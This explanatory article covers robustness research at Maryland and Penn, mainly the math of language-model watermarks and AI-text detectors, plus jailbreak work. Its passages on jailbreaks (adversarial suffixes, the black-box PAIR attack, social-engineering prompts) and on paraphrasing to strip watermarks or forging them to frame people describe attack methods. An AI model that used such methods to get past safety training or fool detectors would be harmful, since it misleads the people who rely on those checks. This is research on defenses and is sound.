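# Robustness research at the University of Maryland and the University of Pennsylvania: watermarks, certified defenses and jailbreaks

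## Which research groups are these, and what do they mean by robustness?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone deliberately alters its input. A spam filter may be accurate on ordinary mail, but it is not robust if misspelling three words gets an advertisement past it. Researchers at the University of Maryland in College Park and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia first studied robustness mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. They later applied their methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Maryland's best-known work on language models concerns detecting AI-generated text, while Penn's concerns prompts that get around a model's safety training.

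### The researchers

Tom Goldstein, an applied mathematician by training, is a professor of computer science at Maryland and directs the university's Center for Machine Learning, according to *Thomas Goldstein*, his profile at the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). His group studied attacks on image recognition and later produced the best-known text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that software can recognize. *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, the University of Maryland's excerpt of a journal editorial, credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with describing the approach in a 2022 talk. It credits John Kirchenbauer, a doctoral student at Maryland, and colleagues with the detection algorithm that followed a year later.

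Soheil Feizi joined Maryland in 2018. A 2026 conference biography, AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, lists him as an associate professor there and chief scientific officer of RELAI, a startup he founded. The two most relevant themes in his *Reliable & Trustworthy AI* are provable defenses, which rule out a whole range of attacks, and the fundamental limits of detecting AI-made text and images, which cap how well any detector can perform. Feizi also has a federal grant of $200,000 a year for five years, partly to strengthen language models against attack, which the University of Maryland announced in *Feizi Receives $1M Award to Advance the Foundations of Reasoning AI Models*.

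Furong Huang, another associate professor of computer science at Maryland, also worked on the theory of detection and reached more hopeful conclusions than Feizi. Her group tests image watermarks as well. She and Goldstein co-wrote a 2024 conference paper, listed in TRAILS's *Furong Huang*. Her interests have since moved toward AI agents and robots. In the University of Maryland interview *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she describes a new laboratory with robot arms and four-legged robots, and models meant to predict the consequences of an action before a machine takes it.

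The work at Penn began in the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering. As of April 2026, George Pappas was a professor there and Hamed Hassani an associate professor. That month, they and several colleagues argued for better safeguards on AI-controlled robots, as Penn Engineering reported in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Eric Wong, an assistant professor of computer and information science, studies how to understand, debug and guarantee the behavior of models that learn from data, according to Penn Engineering's *Eric Wong*. Edgar Dobriban is an associate professor of statistics at the Wharton School, Penn's business school, with a second appointment in computer science. In *Edgar Dobriban*, he names AI safety and robustness among his group's interests. One of his recent papers, with Lei Zhao and Abhay Bhaskar, tests AI agents against instructions that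 an attacker has planted in material the agents read.

Two doctoral students connect these four. Alexander Robey studied at Penn from 2018 to 2024 under Hassani and Pappas, and his publication list shows the move from images to language. In 2019 he and his co-authors estimated how sharply a neural network's output can change when its input changes slightly. In 2022 he published proofs with Dobriban, Hassani and David Hong about the tradeoffs in making a classifier robust. In October 2023 he co-authored both a jailbreak defense, SmoothLLM, and an automated jailbreak attack, PAIR. PAIR's lead author was Patrick Chao, a doctoral student in statistics who was advised by Dobriban and also worked with Wong and Hassani.

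Both have since left Penn. Robey became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2024, and by April 2026 Penn Engineering described him as a former Carnegie Mellon fellow. A Patrick Chao of OpenAI, possibly the same person, signed a public statement by employees of AI companies, according to the copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

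### Inputs and attackers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "watermark", for example, might be split into "water" and "mark". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might have a probability of 97%. After "My favorite color is", a dozen tokens might share most of the probability. A watermark shifts these probabilities slightly throughout a text, while a jailbreak shifts them enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

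An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with pixel changes too faint to notice that a classifier labels "truck". In symbols, let f be the classifier, x the picture and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. A common budget for images lets the attacker change every pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unmodified pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the picture unchanged (δ = 0).

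The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, may change and wants. For example, a student may want a chatbot's essay to pass as human, have a paraphrasing program to reword it, and know nothing about the university's detector. An attacker who can inspect a model's internal numbers has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. PAIR needs only black-box access, and Chao reports that it often succeeds in under twenty queries.

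Claims of robustness mean little without a threat model. A detector of AI text isn't expected to catch a student who discards the chatbot's essay and writes a new one. Deciding which smaller changes a method should withstand is more difficult, and it is harder for text than for pictures. A small enough change to the pixels of a cat photograph leaves a picture of a cat, so a numerical limit on pixel changes is a reasonable stand-in for "the same picture". Text has no equally good measure. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace almost every token and preserve it. Researchers who adapt a method from image classifiers to language models therefore have to decide what counts as a small change, and much of the disagreement about their results stems from that choice.

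### The errors of a detector

Software that detects AI-generated text usually gives each document a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, so one that flags 90 out of 100 chatbot essays has a TPR of 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the operator has to choose between missing more AI text and wrongly accusing more people.

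Small differences in the FPR have large consequences. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, all written by humans. At an FPR of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 of them. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about one essay in every ten batches of that size.

The TPR alone doesn't determine whether an accusation is trustworthy. TRAILS, a research institute that Maryland leads, gives a success rate of almost 90% for Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text from Goldstein's team. If 500 chatbot essays were added to the 10,000 human ones, a hypothetical detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would flag 450 of the chatbot essays and 100 of the human ones, so 18% of the accused would be innocent. With only 100 chatbot essays, it would flag 90 of them and the same 100 human essays, so most of the accused would be innocent. The rarer cheating is, the lower the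 FPR has to be for a flag to be good evidence.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a random AI-made item a higher score than a random human-made one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly.

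The AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it can hide the errors that matter most. A detector might score one human essay in ten, perhaps those in a very formal style, above every AI essay, and the rest below every AI essay. Its AUROC would be 0.9, but any threshold that brought the FPR below 10% would also be above every AI essay's score, so the detector would catch no AI essays at an acceptable error rate. A TPR at a stated low FPR is therefore usually more informative for decisions about individual people.

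### Jailbreaks and how to count them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway, for example by disguising the request. One form is the adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request that makes the model answer it. *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, a Penn Engineering article on Robey's research, explains that these strings are generally nonsensical to a human reader. Adversarial suffixes are the jailbreaks most similar to adversarial images, because the attacker leaves the original request unchanged and searches for an addition that changes the model's output.

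The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, and the choice can change the result considerably. Many academic studies counted an attack as successful if the answer opened with a phrase of agreement. That rule now works badly, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast's account of an interview with Adam Gleave of the safety research organization FAR.AI. OpenAI trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part, so an answer can open with agreement but contain nothing useful to an attacker. FAR.AI instead checks whether the model really complied, whether the answer is relevant to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist for that goal it covers.

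The number of attempts also matters. At an ASR of 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Tested defenses and proved defenses

Researchers have shown an empirical defense to work only against the attacks they tried. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. An empirical defense is like a guard who keeps tall vans out of a parking garage. He has turned away every van so far, but a more persuasive driver may get past him. A certified defense is like a steel beam fixed two meters above the entrance. It stops every rigid vehicle taller than two meters, including models nobody has built yet, but it doesn't stop a thief in a lower car.

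For a classifier, the height of the beam corresponds to a radius r around an input x. A certificate is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The proof covers all changes of that size, including those no researcher has thought to test. It does not show that f(x) was correct, and it does not cover changes larger than r.

The distinction matters because attackers respond to defenses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack to beat it, like a spammer who learns which words a filter counts and misspells them. An empirical defense that stops existing attacks may fail against an adaptive one, so a low ASR is convincing only if the testers tried hard to break that particular defense. This is one reason the same researchers often publish both attacks and defenses. A certificate's proof covers even an attacker who knows everything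 about the defense, as long as the attacker stays within the certificate's limit.

Attackers don't have to stay within the limit. Robey told Penn Engineering that SmoothLLM, which runs a model on slightly altered copies of a prompt, brought the success rate of one suffix attack below 1% on every model he considered. In the same article, he named as a notable concern attacks that persuade a model through social engineering, which have no strange suffix to disrupt.

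## How does Maryland's watermark for language models work?

Detectors such as Binoculars have to recognize AI text without help from the company that runs the model. A watermark makes this easier because the company adds evidence as the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model writes each token, and making the model favor the green ones. The division looks random and changes as the text goes on, so readers are unlikely to notice it. Software given the rule for making these divisions can reconstruct each one and count the green tokens. People who don't know the rule use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while a watermarked model uses many more.

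### Favoring green tokens

A language model first computes a raw score for every token, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The watermark changes the scores just before that conversion:

1. The software applies a hash function to the previous token. A hash function turns an input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input.
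2. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, often a quarter or a half.
3. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the new scores into probabilities and samples the next token.

A detector can repeat the first two steps for every token in a finished text. It needs only the text, the hash function and the generator, so a social media company could check posts without access to the model or the prompt.

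Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ. If a green token had probability p, and all green tokens together had probability G, its new probability is

e^δ p / (1 + (e^δ − 1)G).

For a red token, the numerator is p. At δ = 2, the factor e^δ is about 7.4. Suppose a model assigns "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each. If only "large" is green, its probability rises to 88%. The text loses little, because either word would do.

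Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler "hard" rule that bans red tokens completely. This watermark can be detected in very short texts. If half the vocabulary is green, the chance that a person writes 12 tokens without a red one is 1 in 4,096. But the rule damages the text wherever the model has only one good choice. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack" in many texts, and if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else.

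The "soft" rule, which adds δ to scores instead of banning tokens, mostly avoids this problem. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99.9%, adding δ = 2 to the score of every alternative lowers the probability of "Obama" only to 99.3%. The soft rule therefore mostly affects choices where several tokens would fit.

### Testing a text

The detector starts from the assumption that the writer didn't know the rule. Each of the T tokens then has a probability γ of being green, so the expected number of green tokens is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above the expected one:

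z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In the paper's example, a watermarked passage has 36 tokens and γ is 0.25. An average of 9 tokens would be green by chance, but the passage has 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so z is about 7.3 (the paper's figure gives 7.4). The same model's unwatermarked 56-token answer to the same prompt has a z of 0.31.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of the watermarked result arising by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. Their estimate uses the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for extreme results in short texts. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin flips, gives about 5 in 100 billion, almost 800 times higher but still negligible.

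The paper mostly uses a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. To test how many watermarked texts would pass it, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 news-like texts for roughly 200 tokens each. With γ set to 0.5 and δ to 2, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to pass. The watermarked texts had 159.5 on average, and the detector detected 98.4% of them. With δ = 1, it detected only 77%.

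The detector flagged none of the human texts in the reported runs. But with about 500 texts per run, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would often flag none. The test is therefore much better evidence of how often the detector misses AI texts than of how often it wrongly flags human ones.

A larger δ makes detection easier but distorts the text more. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) measured the green-list watermark's effect on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and factual questions. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1, while a 30-billion-parameter model's fell only about half a point, from 32.6.

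### Why predictable text carries little signal

The watermark can influence only choices that the model has not already made. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the remaining freedom with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a list of token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ),

where m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is lowest when one token has all the probability, and approaches 1 when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary.

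They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least

T × S × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ),

where S is now the average over the text. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the last factor is 0.88 and m is 0.76. For completely predictable text, S is 1/1.76, or 0.57, and the formula gives a green share of 0.88 × 0.57 = 50%. That is exactly what a human writer would produce, so there is no signal. For text in which every token is equally likely, the green share is 88%. The news continuations had an average S of 0.807, which guarantees an expected count of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The actual average of 159.5 was comfortably higher.

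Most of the texts that the detector missed in the sensitivity test were predictable. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all of the remaining 375. In one of the missed texts, the model had reproduced a sports interview almost word for word, and z was −1.13. A person wrote those words, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. Another was a hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a z of only 2.40.

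Computer code is a more serious problem, because one wrong token can break a program. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, tested the green list on three collections of Python problems. They chose settings at which the watermark reduced the model's correct solutions by about a tenth. At an FPR below 5%, the detector caught 40%, 18% and 15% of the AI-written programs in the three collections. Programs are also often short, with human solutions to such problems averaging 57 tokens.

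Lee and colleagues' own method, SWEET, marks and counts only the tokens where the model had several plausible options. It raised the detection rates to 84%, 59% and 38%, with a similar loss of correct solutions. But its detector has to run a language model to estimate which tokens to count, although Lee and colleagues report that a smaller model can do this. One of the main attractions of the original watermark is that its detector doesn't need a language model at all.

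### Repeated phrases and false alarms

The z-test counts every token as separate evidence, which is wrong when a text repeats itself, because the same previous token always produces the same green list. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name 40 times contains 40 green tokens that all result from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

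Fernandez and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing 100,000 Wikipedia passages, each 256 tokens long, with ten secret keys, for a million tests per configuration. The z-test produced far more false alarms than its formula predicts, especially at strict thresholds. One unmarked article about a genus of insects contained a long run of line breaks. The test gave its green count a 10⁻²¹ probability of arising by chance, which would make that count much stronger evidence of AI writing than the one from the watermarked passage in the worked example.

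Fernandez and colleagues solved most of the problem by replacing the bell curve with the exact binomial distribution and counting each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. The measured FPR then matched the predicted one, except that it was slightly higher when the watermark used a single fixed green list for the whole text.

The follow-up study *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect. In theory, a threshold of z = 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1%. Without the correction for repeats, the detector needed a higher threshold to reach that rate, even for long texts, but with the correction the required threshold settled at 3.09. A university that wants a very low FPR should therefore insist on a detector that makes these corrections.

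### How many previous tokens to use

In the original experiments, only one previous token determines the green list, a scheme the follow-up study calls LeftHash. Someone who collects enough watermarked text can see which tokens follow a common word unusually often, and so learn part of that word's green list. A secret key in the hash function prevents outsiders from computing the lists directly, but it doesn't hide these frequencies.

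A longer window of h previous tokens makes the rule harder to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion combinations of one previous token and a next token, and 125 trillion combinations with two previous tokens.

A longer window also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one token can change the green lists of the next h tokens. At γ = 0.5 and h = 5, a single change to fully green text should turn about 2.5 later tokens red. With LeftHash, a change affects at most the altered token and the one after it. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an attacker who knows the hard rule changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text written under it. This creates at most 400 red tokens, and the remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3.

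Their second scheme, SelfHash, uses a window of four tokens and tries to keep both advantages. It computes a separate random-looking number for each token in the window and uses only the smallest. Changing one of the four often leaves the smallest number the same, so the green list doesn't change. SelfHash also includes the candidate for the next token in the calculation, so each candidate gets its own list and counts as green only if it appears on that list. This hides the rule better but takes more computation, so the software checks only the 40 highest-scoring candidates. In the follow-up study, SelfHash's text was as varied as LeftHash's, and its watermark held up better when another model paraphrased the text.

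### Penn's search for the best detection rule

Counting green tokens is a natural way to detect a green-list watermark. Other watermarks leave more complicated traces, and it is less obvious how a detector should combine them. Weijie Su, a statistician at Penn's Wharton School, and his co-authors set out a general method for choosing a detection rule in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan et al., 2024).

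The design begins with an imaginary model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step, the software computes a random-looking number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1 from the earlier text and a secret key. It outputs 0 if ζ is no greater than the model's probability for 0, and 1 otherwise. If that probability is 70%, 0 still appears 70% of the time, but low values of ζ produce 0 and high values produce 1. A detector with the key can recompute ζ and look for this correlation, which a person without the key has no way to produce.

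The detector usually has neither the prompt nor the model, so it can't compute the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore look for a pivotal statistic, a number computed from each token and its ζ whose distribution is the same for all human text. Because this distribution is known, the detector can set its threshold for any desired false positive rate.

The remaining choice is how to score each value of the statistic before summing. Li and colleagues show that the share of missed AI texts falls roughly like e^(−Rn) or faster, where n is the number of tokens and R depends on the scoring rule. They then look for the rule with the largest worst-case R, assuming that no token ever has a probability above 1 − Δ. Without this assumption, the worst case is a text made entirely of choices like "Obama" after "Barack", for which R is zero under every rule.

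They applied the method to a watermark by Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 talk preceded the Maryland paper. Aaronson's scheme gives every token w a random-looking number U between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of (log U)/P, where P is the model's probability for that token. In theory this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the chosen tokens tend to have values of U close to 1. Aaronson's detector scores each token as −log(1 − U). Li and colleagues proved that a different score is better in the worst case. For Δ below one half, it is

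log(U^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + U^((1−Δ)/Δ)).

In tests on two small open models, the new rule missed fewer watermarked texts than the older rules. The false positive rate usually stayed between 4% and 6%, against a target of 5%. These results support the ranking of the rules, but a 5% false positive rate is much too high for accusing individual students. Users also have to choose Δ without knowing the model's probabilities, and Li and colleagues leave open how best to do this.

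The theory is less useful for the green list, because each token is either green or red and a scoring rule has no finer differences to use. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) notes that even a more elaborate family of tests reduces to the original green count.

### Removing the bias in word choice

Li and colleagues also criticize the green list for being biased, meaning that it changes how often the model chooses each token. These changes don't cancel out on average over all secret keys, although Fernandez and colleagues had written that they do. For example, suppose a model has two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and exactly one of them is green. At δ = 2, the likelier token's probability becomes 98.5% when it is green and 55% when it is red. The average is 77%, below the original 90%.

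Xie, Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, removed this bias while keeping the green and red lists. At each step, the software adds up the model's probabilities for the green tokens and computes a random-looking number ζ between 0 and 1. If ζ is no greater than the green total, the software picks a green token. Otherwise, it picks a red one. It chooses among the tokens of that color in proportion to the model's original probabilities. If green tokens have a total probability of 60%, the software picks a green one 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

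The detector checks whether the token colors match the values of ζ, because counting green tokens would no longer reveal the watermark. In this example, ζ is always between 0 and 0.6 for a green token in watermarked text and between 0.6 and 1 for a red one. The detector scores a green token as ζ and a red token as 1 − ζ. The average score is 0.26 for watermarked text and 0.5 for human text, so a low average indicates a watermark. The two averages are almost equal when the total probability of the green tokens is close to 0% or 100%, so predictable text is still hard to mark.

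Xie and colleagues compared the methods on 200 questions from each of two collections, using Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. At a false positive rate of 1% and with two previous tokens in the window, they detected their own watermark in 97.5% of the answers to financial questions and the green-list watermark in 65.5%. On general questions, the rates were 99% and 91%.

The size of this advantage depends partly on the settings. Xie and colleagues ran the green list at δ = 1, while the Maryland group used δ = 2 in its main sensitivity test. On the financial questions, the green-list answers were slightly closer in meaning to the model's unmarked answers. Aaronson's watermark was about as detectable as the new one, at 95% and 100%, but its text was somewhat more repetitive. The experiment is good evidence that a watermark can be both unbiased and easy to detect, but it doesn't show that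 the green list performs badly at its usual strength.

Editing complicates the choice of detection rule because only some tokens still carry the mark. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024), also from Su's group, proves that adding up scores is not optimal for heavily edited text as its length grows without limit. Xie and colleagues derived a similar result for their watermark. They assumed that the share of the m green tokens still carrying the mark shrinks like m^(−p) and that the strength of each remaining mark shrinks like m^(−q). Adding up scores works reliably if p + q < 1/2. Higher criticism, which looks for a small group of extreme values instead of an unusual total, works under the weaker condition 2p + q < 1.

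In practice, the simpler method of adding up the scores did at least as well as higher criticism in every comparison on answers of roughly 300 to 370 scored tokens. For the financial questions, it detected 97.5%, against 92% for higher criticism. In simulations, it also tended to do better up to about 1,000 tokens. Higher criticism has a real theoretical advantage, but most essays and posts are too short to benefit from it.

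Two later papers go beyond a single yes-or-no verdict to handle documents with several authors. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a document is watermarked, and *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies how to find the marked passages. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) develops tests that a detector can update after every token, with guarantees that hold for texts of any finite length.

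Repeated phrases are still a problem for this approach. Su and several co-authors returned to them in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), which points out that repeats break the independence assumption behind their own earlier framework. The promised FPR is then no longer guaranteed, and comparisons between watermarks are unreliable if they ignore repeats. Counting each phrase once helps in practice, but the paper describes such remedies as heuristic and says they still largely lack a systematic statistical analysis.

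## Do watermarks and detectors still work after text is rewritten?

Laboratory tests of watermarks usually begin with text exactly as the model wrote it, but people shorten a chatbot's answer, reword it or paste part of it into their own writing, sometimes to avoid detection. Two groups at Maryland tested how well the green-list watermark survives such changes, and their results seem to conflict. Goldstein's group concluded that the watermark remains detectable if the rewritten text is long enough. Feizi's group found that repeated paraphrasing could hide the watermark in about nine out of ten passages.

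### Two tests with different results

In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write watermarked text with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, then each reworded the texts completely. The detector's AUROC was above 0.999 before the rewriting. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started with about 600. The detector did better on the longer texts even though Dipper had shortened them to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300.

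People removed more of the watermark than either program did. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked answers to evade the detector while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates to the three best. The detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

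In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested watermark detection on 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 human passages of about 300 tokens each, using programs to paraphrase the watermarked ones up to five times in a row. At a false positive rate of 1%, one round lowered the share of watermarked passages detected from 99.8% to 80.7% with Dipper, and to 54.6% with a small general-purpose chatbot. Two rounds brought it below 50% in every setting, and five rounds below 20%. The final version of the paper highlights a drop from 99.3% to 9.7%. An attacker who could also see the detector's scores reduced detection to 4.0%.

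Dipper's paraphrases were usable but not perfect. On a five-point scale, human raters gave 70% of them one of the top two scores for preserving the content, and 89% for grammar and text quality. After five rounds of paraphrasing, 61% scored that high for content. A spammer might not mind that loss, but a student or journalist would have to check every passage.

### How much text a weakened watermark needs

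A paraphrase rarely removes every trace of a watermark, because the writer keeps some names, technical terms and stock phrases. Suppose green tokens remain more common than chance predicts by a fraction ε (epsilon), so that a text of T tokens contains γT(1 + ε) of them instead of γT. Putting this count into the z-test gives

z = γTε / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = ε√(Tγ / (1 − γ)).

Solving for T gives the length at which the average text reaches a chosen threshold z:

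T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

At z = 4 and γ = 0.25, the required length is 48/ε² tokens, so halving ε quadruples it. If ε is 0.5, 37.5% of the tokens are green instead of 25%, and the average text needs 192 tokens. If ε is 0.2, 30% are green, and the average text needs 1,200.

About half of the texts would miss the threshold at these lengths, because the formula describes the average. If tokens are independent, detecting 90% of the texts would take about 350 tokens per text at ε = 0.5 and 2,150 at ε = 0.2. Detecting the watermark after the students' rewriting took about 800 tokens at a stricter threshold, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.26.

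### Why both results can be right

The papers' results seem to conflict partly because they use different measures. If the scores of human and AI texts form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a TPR of only about 20% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to about 30%. The same result could therefore look like success in one paper and failure in the other. Under the same assumption, the TPR of 9.7% in Feizi's group's test corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. This is worse than the Goldstein group's results, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

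Differences in the amount of rewriting and the length of the text may explain the rest of the gap. Goldstein's group had each program reword a text once, while Feizi's group repeated the process. Feizi's group also found that the attack worked better on shorter passages. After repeated paraphrasing, the detector did little better than guessing on passages of 50 or 100 tokens.

When the remaining signal is very weak, longer texts help less than the formula might suggest. A TPR of 9.7% at an FPR of 1% implies an average z of about 1. Because z grows with the square root of the length, a 300-token passage with that signal would have to be about 15 times longer, or roughly 4,500 tokens, for the average z to reach 4. Evidence does accumulate with length, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue, but few essays and almost no social media posts are that long.

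A better detector can recover some of the loss without any change to the watermark. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, look for local clusters of green tokens instead of relying on one total. Their software also paraphrases the text further and measures how much the pattern changes. After eight rounds of paraphrasing, the detector had an AUROC of 0.912 on texts of 1,500 tokens. That is impressive, but under the bell-curve assumption it would mean a TPR of only about a third at an FPR of 1%. Because the software relies on a trained classifier, its operator can't calculate the FPR from a simple formula, which was possible with the original test.

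### Watermarked passages in human documents

Copying a watermarked AI-written paragraph into a longer human document weakens the evidence of a watermark, even if nobody changes a word. Suppose half the tokens in a 150-token passage are green, when chance predicts a quarter (γ = 0.25). The passage has a z-score of 7.1 on its own, but in a 600-token document whose other tokens are green only as often as chance predicts, the score falls to 3.5, below the usual threshold of 4.

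Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested such mixtures but report inconsistent results for 600-token documents in which 150 tokens, a quarter of the text, are watermarked. They give an AUROC above 0.95 in their summary but below 0.85 in their detailed results.

They also propose a detector called WinMax, which searches for the continuous stretch of text with the highest z. It did much better than the ordinary test when only a tenth of the document was watermarked. WinMax needs a higher threshold to keep the same FPR, because the highest of many scores is more likely to be large by chance.

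A company could instead store everything its model writes and search that database for similar text. In the Goldstein group's tests, this retrieval method matched or beat the watermark on paraphrased text. It did worse than the watermark on documents that mixed model and human text, because the added human text makes the whole document less similar to the stored answer. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced the retrieval method's detection accuracy from 100% to below 60%. They also point out that storing users' conversations creates a serious privacy problem.

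### Forged watermarks

Someone can also try to make human-written text look AI-generated, which researchers call spoofing. Sadasivan and colleagues studied a small model's output and learned enough about its green lists to write text that the detector flagged. Their forgeries reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013, so a forged human text almost always scored higher than a text the model had written. In one example, a readable but repetitive paragraph had a z-score of 4.36.

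The experiment was a proof of concept that covered only 181 common words, required a million queries to the model, and targeted LeftHash, whose one-token window makes its rule relatively easy to learn. Even so, it shows that a high z, which is evidence that a text follows the secret rule, doesn't prove that the model wrote it.

If someone forges text so that a detector attributes it to a model, the public may blame the model's company for an insult or propaganda, or a student may be accused of cheating on an essay. Sadasivan and colleagues fooled the retrieval method with forged text in every case they tried, and they warn that a teacher could do the same to frame an innocent student.

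Detectors that don't use watermarks have a similar weakness. When a simulated malicious co-author added a suspicious passage to a human-written document, the false positive rate of DetectGPT, an early detector, rose from 14.5% to 55.5% at a true positive rate of 90%. However, a classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of its older GPT-2 model was almost unaffected.

### Binoculars: detection without a watermark

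Watermarks can't identify text from a model whose operator never added one. Detectors for such text often use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. This measure is unreliable when the detector doesn't have the prompt. For example, if someone asks a model for a story about a capybara astrophysicist, the story will contain an unlikely combination of words even though a machine wrote it.

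Binoculars, the detector from Goldstein's group, corrects for this by comparing the actual surprise with the surprise to expect from a machine. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use two closely related versions of an open model called Falcon. At each position in the text, let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the two versions give to token v, and let xᵢ be the token that actually appears at position i. The score is

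B = [−Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)] / [−Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)].

The numerator is one model's total surprise at the text, and the denominator is what its surprise would be on average if the other model had chosen each token. A human writer's choices usually produce more surprise than the other model's would, so human text tends to score higher. Binoculars classifies a text as AI-generated if it scores below about 0.90. The capybara story, which GPT-4 wrote, had unusually high surprise but scored only 0.73.

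Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts across several types of documents at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although Hans and colleagues had not trained it on any ChatGPT output. On another large collection, it detected 92% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of GPT-4's. Asking a model to write like a pirate reduced the detection rate by about one percentage point.

Hans and colleagues also tested essays by people learning English, because an earlier study had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of such essays. Binoculars classified 99.67% of them correctly. This is a large improvement, but the implied FPR of 0.33% is still about 33 times the rate in the headline result, so a low FPR on one kind of writing doesn't guarantee the same rate on another.

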